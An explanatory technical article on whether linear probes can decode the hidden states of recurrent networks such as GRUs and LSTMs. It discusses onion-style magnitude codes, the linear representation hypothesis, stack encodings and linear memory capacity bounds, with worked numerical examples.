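# Whether linear probes can recover the internal state of recurrent networks such as GRUs and LSTMs

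## Recurrent states, linear probes and what it means to recover a state

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and stores what it retains in a fixed-size vector. A linear probe is a classifier that uses only weighted sums of that vector's entries. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, with 64 numbers in the vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The networks reproduced about 97% of new sequences without an error, but a linear probe recovered about 1% of the sequences from the same vector.

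The networks must have stored the sequences in those 64 numbers, since they had nowhere else to keep them. It is much less clear how the numbers encode a sequence, or what a researcher can conclude when a linear probe recovers almost nothing. Linear probes are a standard tool for studying neural networks of every kind. Recurrent networks lost ground after 2017 to transformers, which keep their whole input available instead of compressing it into one vector. Interest has since returned with structured state-space models, a newer family that also passes a state from step to step, and Csordás and colleagues chose their subject partly with those models in mind.

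### The hidden state of a GRU

A recurrent network applies one function over and over:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, usually a learned vector that represents one token (a word, letter or other symbol), and $h_t$ is the hidden state, a vector with $N$ entries. The network computes its output at each step from $h_t$. Because $h_t$ stays the same size however long the input is, information about a longer input has to fit in the same $N$ entries.

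In the simplest version, $h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$, every step replaces the whole vector with newly computed values, and training such a network to retain something over many steps is difficult. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a remedy that later became known as the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. They built it for translation: one recurrent network read an English phrase, and a second produced the French phrase from the first network's final hidden state, a summary with 1,000 entries. The standard equations are

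$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$u_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the constants $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $u_t$ is a candidate for the new state, and the reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

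The update gate $z_t$ sets how far each entry of the state moves from its old value toward a candidate value. If an entry is 0.8, its candidate is −0.4 and its gate is 0.25, the new value is three quarters of 0.8 plus one quarter of −0.4, which is 0.5. A gate of 0 leaves the entry unchanged, and a gate of 1 replaces it with the candidate. Each entry has its own gate, so a GRU can hold some entries fixed while updating others, or fade all of them together. Because each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a $\tanh$, entries that start between −1 and 1 stay in that range.

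Cho and colleagues wrote the update gate the other way round, with values near 1 keeping the old state. The form above is the one used in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) and by Csordás and colleagues. The two forms can express the same networks, but "the gate closes" can be misread if it refers to a value near 0, which keeps the old state in the form above and replaces it in Cho and colleagues' form.

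### The two vectors of an LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older than the GRU. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published it in 1997, and according to Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, the original had no forget gate; later work added it, along with direct connections from the cell to the gates that many implementations leave out. Without those connections the equations are

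$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The vector $c_t$ is the cell state. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the previous cell state is kept, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ is added. An LSTM controls these two amounts separately, whereas a GRU controls both with one update gate. The hidden state $h_t$ is a filtered copy of the cell state, in which the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of each entry passes to the rest of the network. A GRU has no such filter and, as Chung and colleagues put it, exposes its full content at every step.

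An LSTM's complete state is the pair $(c_t, h_t)$, which is everything the next step depends on besides the new input. A probe on $h_t$ alone can miss much of what $c_t$ stores. When an output gate is near 0, the matching entry of the hidden state is near 0 whatever the cell contains, and the stored value may not appear in the hidden state until many steps later. The $\tanh$ also compresses large values. An entry of the cell state can grow by as much as 1 at each step, so it can work as a counter, but $\tanh(3)$ is 0.995 and $\tanh(4)$ is 0.999, so counts of three and four are hard to tell apart from the hidden state.

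Probing $c_t$ instead has the reverse problem, because the probe may pick up information that a closed output gate is blocking from the rest of the network at that time step. A result about "the LSTM's state" therefore means little unless we know which vector the researchers probed, and a probe that fails on one vector may still succeed on the other. Csordás and colleagues used GRUs, even though LSTMs are more common, because a GRU has a single state to intervene on.

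### What a linear probe computes

The word "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who attached small classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and likened them to thermometers placed at many points of a machine. For a state $h$ and $K$ possible answers, their probe is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

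The matrix $W$ has one row for each answer. An answer's score is the dot product of its row with the state, plus a constant. The softmax turns the $K$ scores into probabilities without changing their order. Each row of $W$ is a direction in the space of possible states, and the score measures how far the state lies along it. With two possible answers, the probe divides the space with a flat boundary. For a numerical target, such as a count, the probe is an ordinary linear regression, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$.

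Researchers freeze a trained network, run it on many inputs and record the hidden state at a chosen step, such as just after the last symbol of a sequence. They pair each recorded state with a label, such as the identity of the third symbol, and fit $W$ and $b$ to predict the label from the state. Then they measure accuracy on new inputs, because a probe with enough weights can score well on its training examples by memorising them.

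One can recover a whole sequence by using several such probes in parallel. The linear probe of Csordás and colleagues computed 30 scores, one per symbol, for each of the nine positions, all at once from the same 64 numbers.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, expresses a probe's accuracy as a function of the original network, the data that trained it, the probe, and the probe's labelled data. Poor optimization is fairly easy to rule out as a cause of low accuracy when the probe is linear. As Alain and Bengio point out, fitting a linear probe with the usual loss is a convex problem, so training cannot settle in a poor local solution. If the probe fails despite ample data and training, probably no good set of weights exists.

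Non-linear probes can compute more. The common choice is a small multilayer network, or MLP, which inserts a layer with a bend in it:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \max(0, W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

Another choice is a recurrent decoder, a new recurrent network that starts from the recorded state and produces the sequence one token at a time. If it also receives each of its outputs as its next input, this is called autoregressive decoding. Its advantage over the linear probe and the MLP is that it can change the state between tokens. However, a strong probe may learn the task from the labels instead of finding the answer in the state, so many researchers prefer linear probes.

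In the GRUs of Csordás and colleagues, the output layer is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_o h_t + b_o)$, which has the same form as a linear probe. So when the network repeats a sequence correctly, a linear readout recovers the due token at every step. The outside probe's task is harder because it must recover all the tokens from one state, without the non-linear updates that the network performs between outputs.

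### Information that is present, decodable or used

"The state contains the sequence" can mean three different things, which a toy network helps to distinguish. Suppose the network reads words with zero to four a's and has to report whether a word has at least three. Its hidden state has two entries. The first is $n/4$, where $n$ is the number of a's, and the second is 1 if the word began with a capital letter and 0 otherwise. The output layer gives the second entry a weight of zero and outputs "yes" when the first exceeds 5/8.

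Whether $n$ is odd or even is *present* in this state, because the first entry gives $n$ exactly, but no linear probe can decode it. A linear probe on the count gives one answer below a cut-off and the other above it, while even and odd numbers alternate. If the five counts are equally common and independent of capitals, the best cut-off is right for three of the five, no better than always answering "even". An MLP with a few hidden units can classify all five correctly.

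The capital letter is *linearly decodable* with perfect accuracy because the probe can simply read the second entry. The network doesn't use this entry, since changing it by hand from 0 to 1 leaves every answer the same. Whether $n$ reaches three is also present and decodable, but the network *uses* this information, since changing the first entry from 1/4 to 1 flips the answer from "no" to "yes".

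If the same state feeds a further non-linear layer that has to report odd or even, the network's answers depend on a property that a linear probe on the state still cannot decode. The same is true of the GRUs that repeat sequences.

A state is present in a network if the hidden vector contains information about it, in the technical sense of information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this sense with a photograph of a lion. A hexadecimal dump of the image file contains more information than the displayed picture, but a person could recognize the lion only from the picture. A successful probe of any kind proves that the information is present, whereas a failed one proves only that this type of probe did not find it with this much data. Early work was less careful about this. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote in a 2018 paper on recurrent networks, quoted by Belinkov, that "low accuracy suggests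 this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues drew much the same conclusion in 2017, but allowed that the property might be there, only not "in a useful way".

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence against the older reading. White and colleagues (2021) found that a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes across several languages. In the repeat task, no probe is needed to establish that information is present in the state. Once the input ends, the network receives a start signal and then only its own previous outputs, so whatever it reproduces correctly must have come through the state.

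Decoding a property from a network's state doesn't show that the network uses it, because the probe and the network never interact. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a property didn't help with the task, and probes could still predict it from the networks' states. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's internal vectors by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing some easily decoded properties had little effect on the model's predictions. To show use, one has to alter the state, as the toy example did by hand, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

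### Whole sequences and single tokens

The 97% and the 1% are both exact-match accuracies, which count a sequence as correct only if every token is right. Csordás and colleagues label the probe's figure "accuracy", but random guessing among 30 symbols would get 3.3% of tokens right, so 1% makes sense only as a share of whole sequences.

Exact match is a harsh measure. If a probe reads each token correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it recovers a sequence of $L$ tokens with probability $p^L$. For nine tokens:

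| Each token correct | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|
| 99% | 91% |
| 95% | 63% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% |

A probe that correctly decoded 60% of the tokens in nine-token sequences would be eighteen times as accurate as guessing, but would still score 1% on exact match.

Errors are seldom independent, so exact match can be much higher or lower than independence would predict. Suppose average per-token accuracy is again 90%. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of the sequences, exact match is 90%. If the probe instead decodes eight positions perfectly and the ninth only 10% of the time, exact match is 10%. The second pattern is a realistic concern for recurrent networks, where some positions may well be easier to decode than others.

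The 1% result from Csordás and colleagues shows that a linear probe cannot replace the network's own decoder. They do not report how many individual tokens their probes read correctly, and this cannot be calculated from the table because their sequences vary in length.

### The linear representation hypothesis

One reason to expect a linear probe to succeed is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space (the space of possible values of their internal vectors). A feature here is any property of the input that a researcher might look for, such as the symbol in third place. Elhage and colleagues put the hypothesis into its current form in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis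 to justify a linear method without testing it.

In 2024 Lewis Smith distinguished a strong form of the claim, that *all* features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that *some* are.

One real counterexample is enough to refute the strong form. A failed linear probe is a counterexample only if the network contains the information and uses it, since the strong form covers only features in use. The probe's labels must also match the distinction the network draws. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied in 2023, trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which suggested a non-linear code. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes reached 99%.

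The weak form is out of reach of any such result. However many linear probes fail, a defender can reply that those features were not among the "some", and Lee and colleagues doubt for this reason that the weak form deserves the name of hypothesis. They propose to tie every claim to a particular network $M$, a location $l$ in it, a feature $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and constants $b$ keep the average error within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

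$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\right] \leq \varepsilon.$$

In this formula, $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is the vector that the network computes at that location for input $x$, $y_f(x)$ is the correct label, and $\ell_f$ measures the error. In their scheme, whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention. For the small GRUs, the location is the state after the last input symbol, the feature is the full sequence, and the inputs are random strings of up to nine symbols. An exact-match accuracy of 1% refutes the claim of linear representation for that combination of location, feature and inputs at any reasonable tolerance. The claim could still hold for a larger GRU on the same task, where the linear probe of Csordás and colleagues recovered up to 99% of the sequences.

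## Two ways to store a sequence in one vector

Csordás and colleagues concluded that GRUs of different sizes store the same nine symbols in different ways. Their largest networks, with 512 or 1,024 entries in the hidden state, give each position in the sequence its own part of the state. Their smallest, with 48 or 64 entries, use the same directions for every position and encode the order of the symbols by magnitude. Both kinds of state contain the sequence, but a linear probe can recover it only when each position has its own part.

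### A separate part of the state for each position

A position-specific subspace is a set of directions in the hidden state that the network reserves for the token at one position. For example, a network could store two tokens, each +1 or −1, in a state with two entries, $h = (x_1, x_2)$. A linear probe can recover the second token exactly by putting all its weight on the second entry. The reserved directions don't have to line up with single entries. If the state is $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$, a linear probe can still recover $x_2$ by subtracting half the second entry from half the first.

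The update gates of a GRU can produce this layout. If a group of entries has open gates when the third token arrives and closed gates (near 0) from then on, those entries still hold the third token at the end of the input. Csordás and colleagues plotted the gates of a 1,024-entry GRU and saw that groups of gates closed sharply at different steps, which were the same whatever the input.

If each position has its own subspace, a vector with 64 entries leaves about seven dimensions for each of nine positions. Csordás and colleagues argue that a network with separate subspaces must distinguish a direction for every pairing of symbol and position, about 300 by their count (30 × 9 is 270), whereas a network that reuses its directions needs only 30. It is plausible that this pushes a small network to reuse directions, but 64 entries are enough for a code that a linear probe can read. GRUs of that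 size also solved the task without receiving their own outputs as feedback, and linear probes then recovered most of the sequences.

### The same directions at different sizes

An onion representation adds the vectors of all the tokens together, after shrinking each by an amount that depends on its position:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{L} s_j\, e(x_j), \qquad s_1 > s_2 > \dots > s_L > 0.$$

Here $e(x_j)$ is the vector for the symbol at position $j$, and $s_j$ is the scale for that position. A symbol has the same vector wherever it occurs, so a symbol that occurs twice adds the same direction to the state twice, at two different scales. The name refers to a decoder having to peel off the largest layer before it can read the next.

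A state with a single entry is enough to show why this defeats a linear probe. Take two tokens, each +1 or −1, and let $h = x_1 + 0.4x_2$. There are four possible states:

| First token | Second token | State |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |

The sign of the state gives the first token. As the state rises from −1.4 to 1.4, the second token goes from −1 to +1, back to −1, then to +1 again. As with the odd and even counts earlier, no single cut-off can separate the two values, and the best cut-offs get three of the four cases right. For example, predicting +1 for states above −1 and −1 for states below it is wrong only for 0.6.

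A decoder that works in steps always recovers both tokens. It reads the first token from the sign of $h$, subtracts that token to leave exactly $0.4x_2$, and reads the second token from the sign of the remainder. For example, if $h = 0.6$, it reads +1, subtracts 1 to get −0.4, and reads −1. The procedure is non-linear because the amount it subtracts depends on the sign of $h$.

Longer sequences widen the gap. If each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before, the best cut-off is right in five of eight cases for the third of three tokens, and in 257 of 512 for the ninth of nine, barely better than chance. An MLP could recover the ninth token in principle. But the correct answer changes 511 times along the line, so a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units would need at least 510 of them, while the step-by-step decoder repeats the same two operations nine times.

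In an onion code, a mistake in reading one token can cause mistakes in later ones. If noise led the decoder to read the first token of the state 0.6 as −1, it would subtract −1, get 1.6, and then misread the second token as well. With separate subspaces, an error at one position doesn't affect the others. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) draws a similar contrast between codes with a linear readout, where a small measurement error causes a proportionally small error in the result, and compact non-linear codes such as a list of values with their addresses, where one corrupted address can ruin the result. The decoder also has to read an onion code in order, going through the first four tokens to reach the fifth, which suits repeating the sequence but would suit few other tasks.

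### A toy model with the scales set by hand

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model around this idea. It has a memory vector $h$ and a separate number $s$, the current scale. At each step it adds the incoming token's vector to the memory, multiplied by the scale:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + s_t x_t.$$

The scale starts at 1 and is multiplied by $\gamma = 0.4$ at every step, so the tokens enter with scales 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. When the output phase begins, the scale jumps to −1 and shrinks in magnitude by the same factor, to −0.4, then −0.16 and so on. The output layer is a linear layer with a softmax, and the model outputs the token with the highest score.

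To follow an example by hand, suppose that the token vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, which is possible for 30 tokens in 64 dimensions. Suppose too that the output layer scores each token by how far the memory lies along its vector. A token's score is then the sum of the scales at which it occurs. For the sequence "a b b", the scores develop like this:

| Output step | Score of a | Score of b | Output | Amount that feedback removes |
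|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | a | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.56 | b | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 | b | 0.16 |

The model takes each output as its next input and multiplies it by the negative scale. The operation that stored the token therefore also removes it, and the next largest layer becomes the largest.

The factor has to lie below 0.5 so that the later tokens can never outweigh the current one, even if they all pull the same way. Relative to the current token, everything after it adds up to at most

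$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.4$, the later tokens can add up to at most two thirds of the first token's size. For $\gamma = 0.6$, they can add up to one and a half times its size, so decoding can fail at the first step. In the one-number version, the tokens +1, −1, −1, −1 would give $1 - 0.6 - 0.36 - 0.216 = -0.176$, and the decoder would read the first token as −1. At $\gamma = 0.5$, nine tokens would still be decodable in theory, but in the worst case the first token would outweigh the rest by only 1/256 of its size, compared with about a third at $\gamma = 0.4$.

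Training had to find only the token vectors and the output layer's weights, and all five runs reached perfect validation accuracy. Because the schedule of scales was fixed in advance, the model is evidence only that an onion code is good enough for the task. Csordás and colleagues used probes and interventions on trained networks to test whether a GRU would learn such a schedule by itself.

A GRU could at least produce one by closing all its gates gradually. Suppose, for simplicity, that the candidate state at each step depends only on the current token. Token $j$ then contributes to the final state in proportion to

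$$z_j \prod_{k>j} (1 - z_k),$$

its own gate value multiplied by whatever fraction survives each later step. Gate values of 1, 0.286 and 0.103 give the three tokens of a short sequence shares of 0.641, 0.256 and 0.103, each 0.4 times the one before. With a constant gate value below 1 the newest token would have the largest share, and the code would suit repetition in reverse. In a 64-entry GRU, Csordás and colleagues saw the gates close gradually and together over the input, which is what gave them the idea of an onion code.

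### How small the ninth token gets

With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token's contribution is $0.4^8 \approx 0.0007$ times the size of the first. Computers store each entry with limited precision, so a contribution this small can be lost to rounding when added to a large one. The 16-bit format bf16, common in machine learning, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values from 1 to 2 is 1/128, or about 0.008. Adding 0.0007 to 1 in this format gives 1. In the usual 32-bit format the gap is about 0.0000001, and a single entry can hold about eighteen tokens at this factor.

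Csordás and colleagues nevertheless report that their networks learned onion codes easily in bf16. They suggest that the network may store redundant copies across many entries, so that the errors average out. Floating-point numbers are also spaced much more closely near zero. If a symbol occurs only in ninth place and other symbols contribute little to one of its vector's entries, that entry can hold 0.0007 accurately. An entry loses precision when it combines a large and a small contribution, as happens when the same symbol occurs early and late. A trained GRU can also use a factor other than 0.4. The researchers say it is still unclear how many tokens an onion code can hold in practice.

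### A second entry that restores linear decoding

Storing order by size does not always defeat a linear probe. Give the one-number example a second entry in which the second token shrinks by a different amount:

$$h_1 = x_1 + 0.4x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + 0.2x_2.$$

Subtracting $h_2$ from $h_1$ removes the first token, so $x_2 = 5(h_1 - h_2)$. Similarly, $x_1 = 2h_2 - h_1$. Both are weighted sums of the entries, so a linear probe can recover both tokens perfectly. A second entry that copied the first, at full or half size, would not have helped, because the probe needs entries in which the layers shrink at different rates.

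*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) describes the general case, in which each feature has a representation vector that is added to the state and a probe vector that is used to read the feature. Two representation vectors may point in similar directions, as long as each probe vector is at right angles to the other feature's representation vector. In the example, the tokens' representation vectors are (1, 1) and (0.4, 0.2), only 18 degrees apart. The probe vector (5, −5) has a dot product of 0 with the first token's vector and 1 with the second's.

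The probe amplifies noise. Suppose each entry has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probe multiplies the difference of two such errors by five, so its estimate of $x_2$ has an error of about 0.7, and it gets the sign wrong about 8% of the time. The step-by-step decoder uses only the first entry. It has to distinguish +0.4 from −0.4 with an error of 0.1, and it fails less than once in ten thousand attempts. If the two rates were 0.4 and 0.39 instead of 0.4 and 0.2, the probe would have to multiply the difference by 100.

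A GRU adds no random noise to its state, but rounding errors and traces of other tokens have a similar effect. Its entries can also shrink at different rates because each has its own gate. Csordás and colleagues allowed for this when they modelled the code. A linear probe could therefore partly decode even a state organised by size. The linear probe's 1% accuracy on 64-entry networks suggests that any differences in rate were too slight or too irregular to separate nine positions.

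### Whether a sum can be a non-linear code

Calling the onion code non-linear is open to objection, because only its readout is non-linear. The state is a linear function of the token vectors, and Csordás and colleagues describe the map from tokens back to the state as "a simple weighted sum". Editing the state is linear too. To change the second token in the one-number example from −1 to +1, one adds 0.8, whatever the first token is.

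Garg and colleagues capture this distinction by dividing the linear representation hypothesis into two parts. *Linear representation* means that the state is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. *Linear accessibility* means that weighted sums of the state's entries recover those values. Other researchers have often treated the two as equivalent. If "the symbol b is in second place" counts as a feature with value 1 or 0, then an ideal onion code has linear representation exactly, with $s_2\,e(b)$ as the feature's vector, but lacks linear accessibility. By these definitions, the objection is correct but limited.

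An onion code fits less well with a stricter definition of linear representation. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that earlier work had conflated, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second more important and ties it to two properties. Features combine by addition, and scaling a feature's vector makes the same feature stronger or weaker. An onion code has the first property but conflicts with the second, because shrinking the vector for a first-place b to 0.4 of its length produces a b in second place rather than a weaker b in first place.

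*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reads the onion code in the same way, with inner and outer layers as different classes and not as degrees of intensity. (It also credits the finding to experiments on small language models, which Csordás and colleagues did not run.)

I don't think the objection can be rescued by arguing that the scaling property doesn't apply to "b is in second place" because it is a yes-or-no matter. The same vector would then stand both for a b that is fully in second place and for a b that is 40% in first place. In Olah's account, every point along a ray from zero has the same meaning at a different strength, but in an onion code the meaning changes along the ray. Olah also considered a third property, that a linear function can read a feature's intensity up to some noise. The onion code would plainly lack this property, but he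 was not sure it belonged in the definition, and he doubted that any of his definitions would last.

Csordás and colleagues argue that a linear code gives each position its own subspace, so a researcher can read or change one position without knowing the others. In an onion code, every direction mixes several layers, and a researcher can read only the token with the largest remaining scale at any moment. One vector fully describes a linear feature, but describing an onion feature takes a vector for the token, a scale for the position, and a decoder that has already extracted the larger layers.

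Much of this dispute is about the word "linear", since both sides can accept that the state is a sum and that a linear readout of it fails. The readout is what matters for whether a linear probe can recover the state. Lee and colleagues define linear representation by linear decoding, so they list the GRU result among the counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis. *Beyond Decodability* describes the reverse case, in which a linear decoder reads a vision model's features well even though the representation is not a sum of separate parts. For example, in a state with the entries $x_1$ and $x_2(2 + x_1)$, the sign of the second entry always gives $x_2$, but the size of the change needed to flip that sign depends on $x_1$.

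### Stacks stored as digits

The idea of storing a sequence as layers of decreasing size is much older than the GRU. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) used it to prove that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, which can be replaced by two stacks, lists that allow adding and removing items only at the top. The network therefore had to hold a stack of any height in a single number.

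Their solution writes the stack as a fraction in base 4, with the top item as the first digit after the point. The digit 1 stands for a stored 0, and the digit 3 for a stored 1. If $q$ is the current number and $I$ is the item, the operations are

$$\text{push: } q \mapsto \tfrac{1}{4}q + \tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{pop: } q \mapsto 4q - 2I - 1, \qquad \text{top: } \sigma(4q - 2),$$

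where $\sigma$ here cuts off values below 0 and above 1. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is $3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125$. The top operation computes $4 \times 0.8125 - 2 = 1.25$, which $\sigma$ cuts to 1. Popping that item leaves 0.25, the code for a stack that contains only a 0.

Siegelmann and Sontag avoided ordinary binary digits because the top item would be hard to read from them. The binary fractions 0.1000 and 0.0111 are close together but begin with different digits, and longer fractions can be closer still. In the base-4 code, a number with a 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2 and a number with a 1 on top is at least 3/4, so there is a gap between them however tall the stack is. Keeping the factor below 0.5 has the same purpose in the toy model. Since the digits 1 and 3 are 2 − 1 and 2 + 1, the stack code is the one-number onion code with a factor of 0.25, apart from an overall scale and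 an offset that depends only on the height of the stack.

The order of access differs, though. A push shrinks everything already in the stack, so the newest item is always the largest and comes out first. The same operation works at every step, whatever the stack's height. To repeat a sequence in its original order, the network has to keep the oldest token largest and add each new one at a smaller scale. It must therefore also track the scale, which is why the toy model needs its extra number $s$.

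The proof assumes exact fractions and weights chosen by hand. In *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, Bodén and Blair (2003) asked whether training could produce anything similar. They trained networks with only two state units to predict the next letter in strings of up to ten a's followed by the same number of b's. In about 80% of the networks that succeeded, each a multiplied the state's distance from one fixed point by about 0.68 on average, and each b multiplied its distance from another fixed point by about 1.42. After ten a's, the first distance is about 2% of what it was at the start. Because the factors 0.68 and 1.42 nearly cancel, the b's undo the a's one by one until the state crosses the boundary at which the network predicts a new string.

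These networks learned to store information by size. Bodén and Blair credit Wiles and Elman, and Rodriguez and colleagues, with finding the same oscillating solution earlier in simpler recurrent networks. But a string of identical a's is a stack with only one kind of item, so the state only had to hold a count, not a sequence of different symbols. Even so, only about 150 of the 1,200 networks succeeded.

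## Mathematical limits on what a linear readout can recover

Some limits on linear probes depend only on the size of the network's state. The best known comes from reservoir computing, in which researchers leave a recurrent network's internal weights at random values and train only a linear readout. Such a network is useful only if weighted sums of its state can recover past inputs. In 2002 Herbert Jaeger proposed memory capacity as a measure of how much they recover.

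### Linear memory capacity

Suppose that a network with $N$ entries in its hidden state receives one random number $z_t$ at each step, and that inputs and states have mean zero. The capacity at a delay of $\tau$ steps is

$$\mathrm{MC}_\tau = 1 - \frac{\min_w \mathbb{E}\left[(z_{t-\tau} - w \cdot h_t)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(z_t)}.$$

The vector $w$ holds the weights of the best linear readout for that delay. $\mathrm{MC}_\tau$ is the share of the old input's variance that this readout explains, which equals the squared correlation between that input and its reconstruction. The total capacity, MC, is the sum of $\mathrm{MC}_\tau$ over all delays $\tau \ge 0$.

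The total cannot exceed $N$. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, trace this bound to Jaeger's report and credit a 2020 paper by Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega with extending it to recurrent networks in general. The bound requires that the inputs be independent and identically distributed, and that the network have run long enough for the statistics of its state to settle. The network can be arbitrarily non-linear, because only the readout has to be linear.

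The proof is easiest to see by treating each random quantity as a vector, with covariance as the dot product. The past inputs, scaled to variance 1, are then unit vectors at right angles to one another. All possible weighted sums of the state's entries form a space of at most $N$ dimensions, and $\mathrm{MC}_\tau$ is the squared length of the projection of the input from $\tau$ steps ago onto that space. Along any one axis of the space, the squared lengths of all the inputs' projections add up to at most 1, so over at most $N$ perpendicular axes they add up to at most $N$.

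A single linear unit shows what the bound allows. Let $h_t = 0.8h_{t-1} + z_t$. Its capacity at delay $\tau$ is $0.36 \times 0.64^\tau$:

| Delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | All later delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The total is 1. If we replace 0.8 with 0.95, the unit responds to much older inputs but the total is still 1, so the readout recovers each recent input less accurately. A network with three units that passes each input from one unit to the next, $h_t = (z_t, z_{t-1}, z_{t-2})$, has a capacity of 1 at each of the first three delays and 0 afterwards, so its total is 3.

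The bound limits linear reconstruction, not storage. In the one-number code $h = x_1 + 0.4x_2$, where each token is +1 or −1, a linear readout explains 86% of the variance of the first token and 14% of the variance of the second. These fractions again add up to 1, even though the step-by-step decoder recovers both tokens exactly.

### Capacity that goes to non-linear functions

The same argument covers any uncorrelated quantities, including non-linear functions of past inputs. For example, the product $z_{t-1}z_{t-2}$ is uncorrelated with each of its factors. The total capacity for the inputs and such non-linear functions still cannot exceed $N$, so any capacity used for non-linear functions is unavailable for linear memory. Dambre and colleagues described this trade-off in 2012.

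With two tokens, the state $(x_1, x_2)$ has a linear memory capacity of 2. The state $(x_1, x_1x_2)$ has a linear memory capacity of only 1, because its second entry is uncorrelated with either token. The other unit of capacity is for the product $x_1x_2$. A linear regression on this state explains none of the variance of $x_2$, even though the state contains both tokens and multiplying its two entries gives $x_2$.

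Low capacity can also mean that the network's state no longer contains information about earlier inputs. *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2025) studies networks of the form $h_t = \varphi(Ah_{t-1} + Cz_t)$, with random weights and inputs of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$. The function $\varphi$ resembles $\tanh$, but is exactly linear near zero and flat at −1 and +1 for large values. When $\sigma$ is small enough, $\varphi$ stays in its linear range, and the total capacity is $N$. When $\sigma$ is large enough, each new input pushes every entry of the state to −1 or +1 regardless of the previous state. The network then has only two possible states, one for each value of the latest input, so its capacity is 1 and no decoder, linear or nonlinear, could recover an older input.

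The proof covers these two extremes, and simulations of 30-unit networks covered the range between them. As the inputs grew, capacity fell to 1 in all three families of random weights, although the networks themselves had not changed. Ballarin and colleagues conclude that memory capacity has no practical value for comparing networks. In a trained GRU or LSTM, the scale of the inputs results from training, so we may learn little about the network in use from a capacity measured at another scale.

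### Estimates above and below the true capacity

The total capacity of a linear network with random weights is almost always exactly $N$. If each input enters through the weights $C$ and the matrix $A$ multiplies the state at every step, an input from $j$ steps ago lies along $A^jC$. The capacity equals the number of independent directions among $C, AC, \dots, A^{N-1}C$, and for random weights drawn from any continuous distribution these are independent with probability 1. Many published simulations nevertheless reported lower values, and researchers designed networks to raise them. Ballarin and colleagues found that numerical errors caused the lower values.

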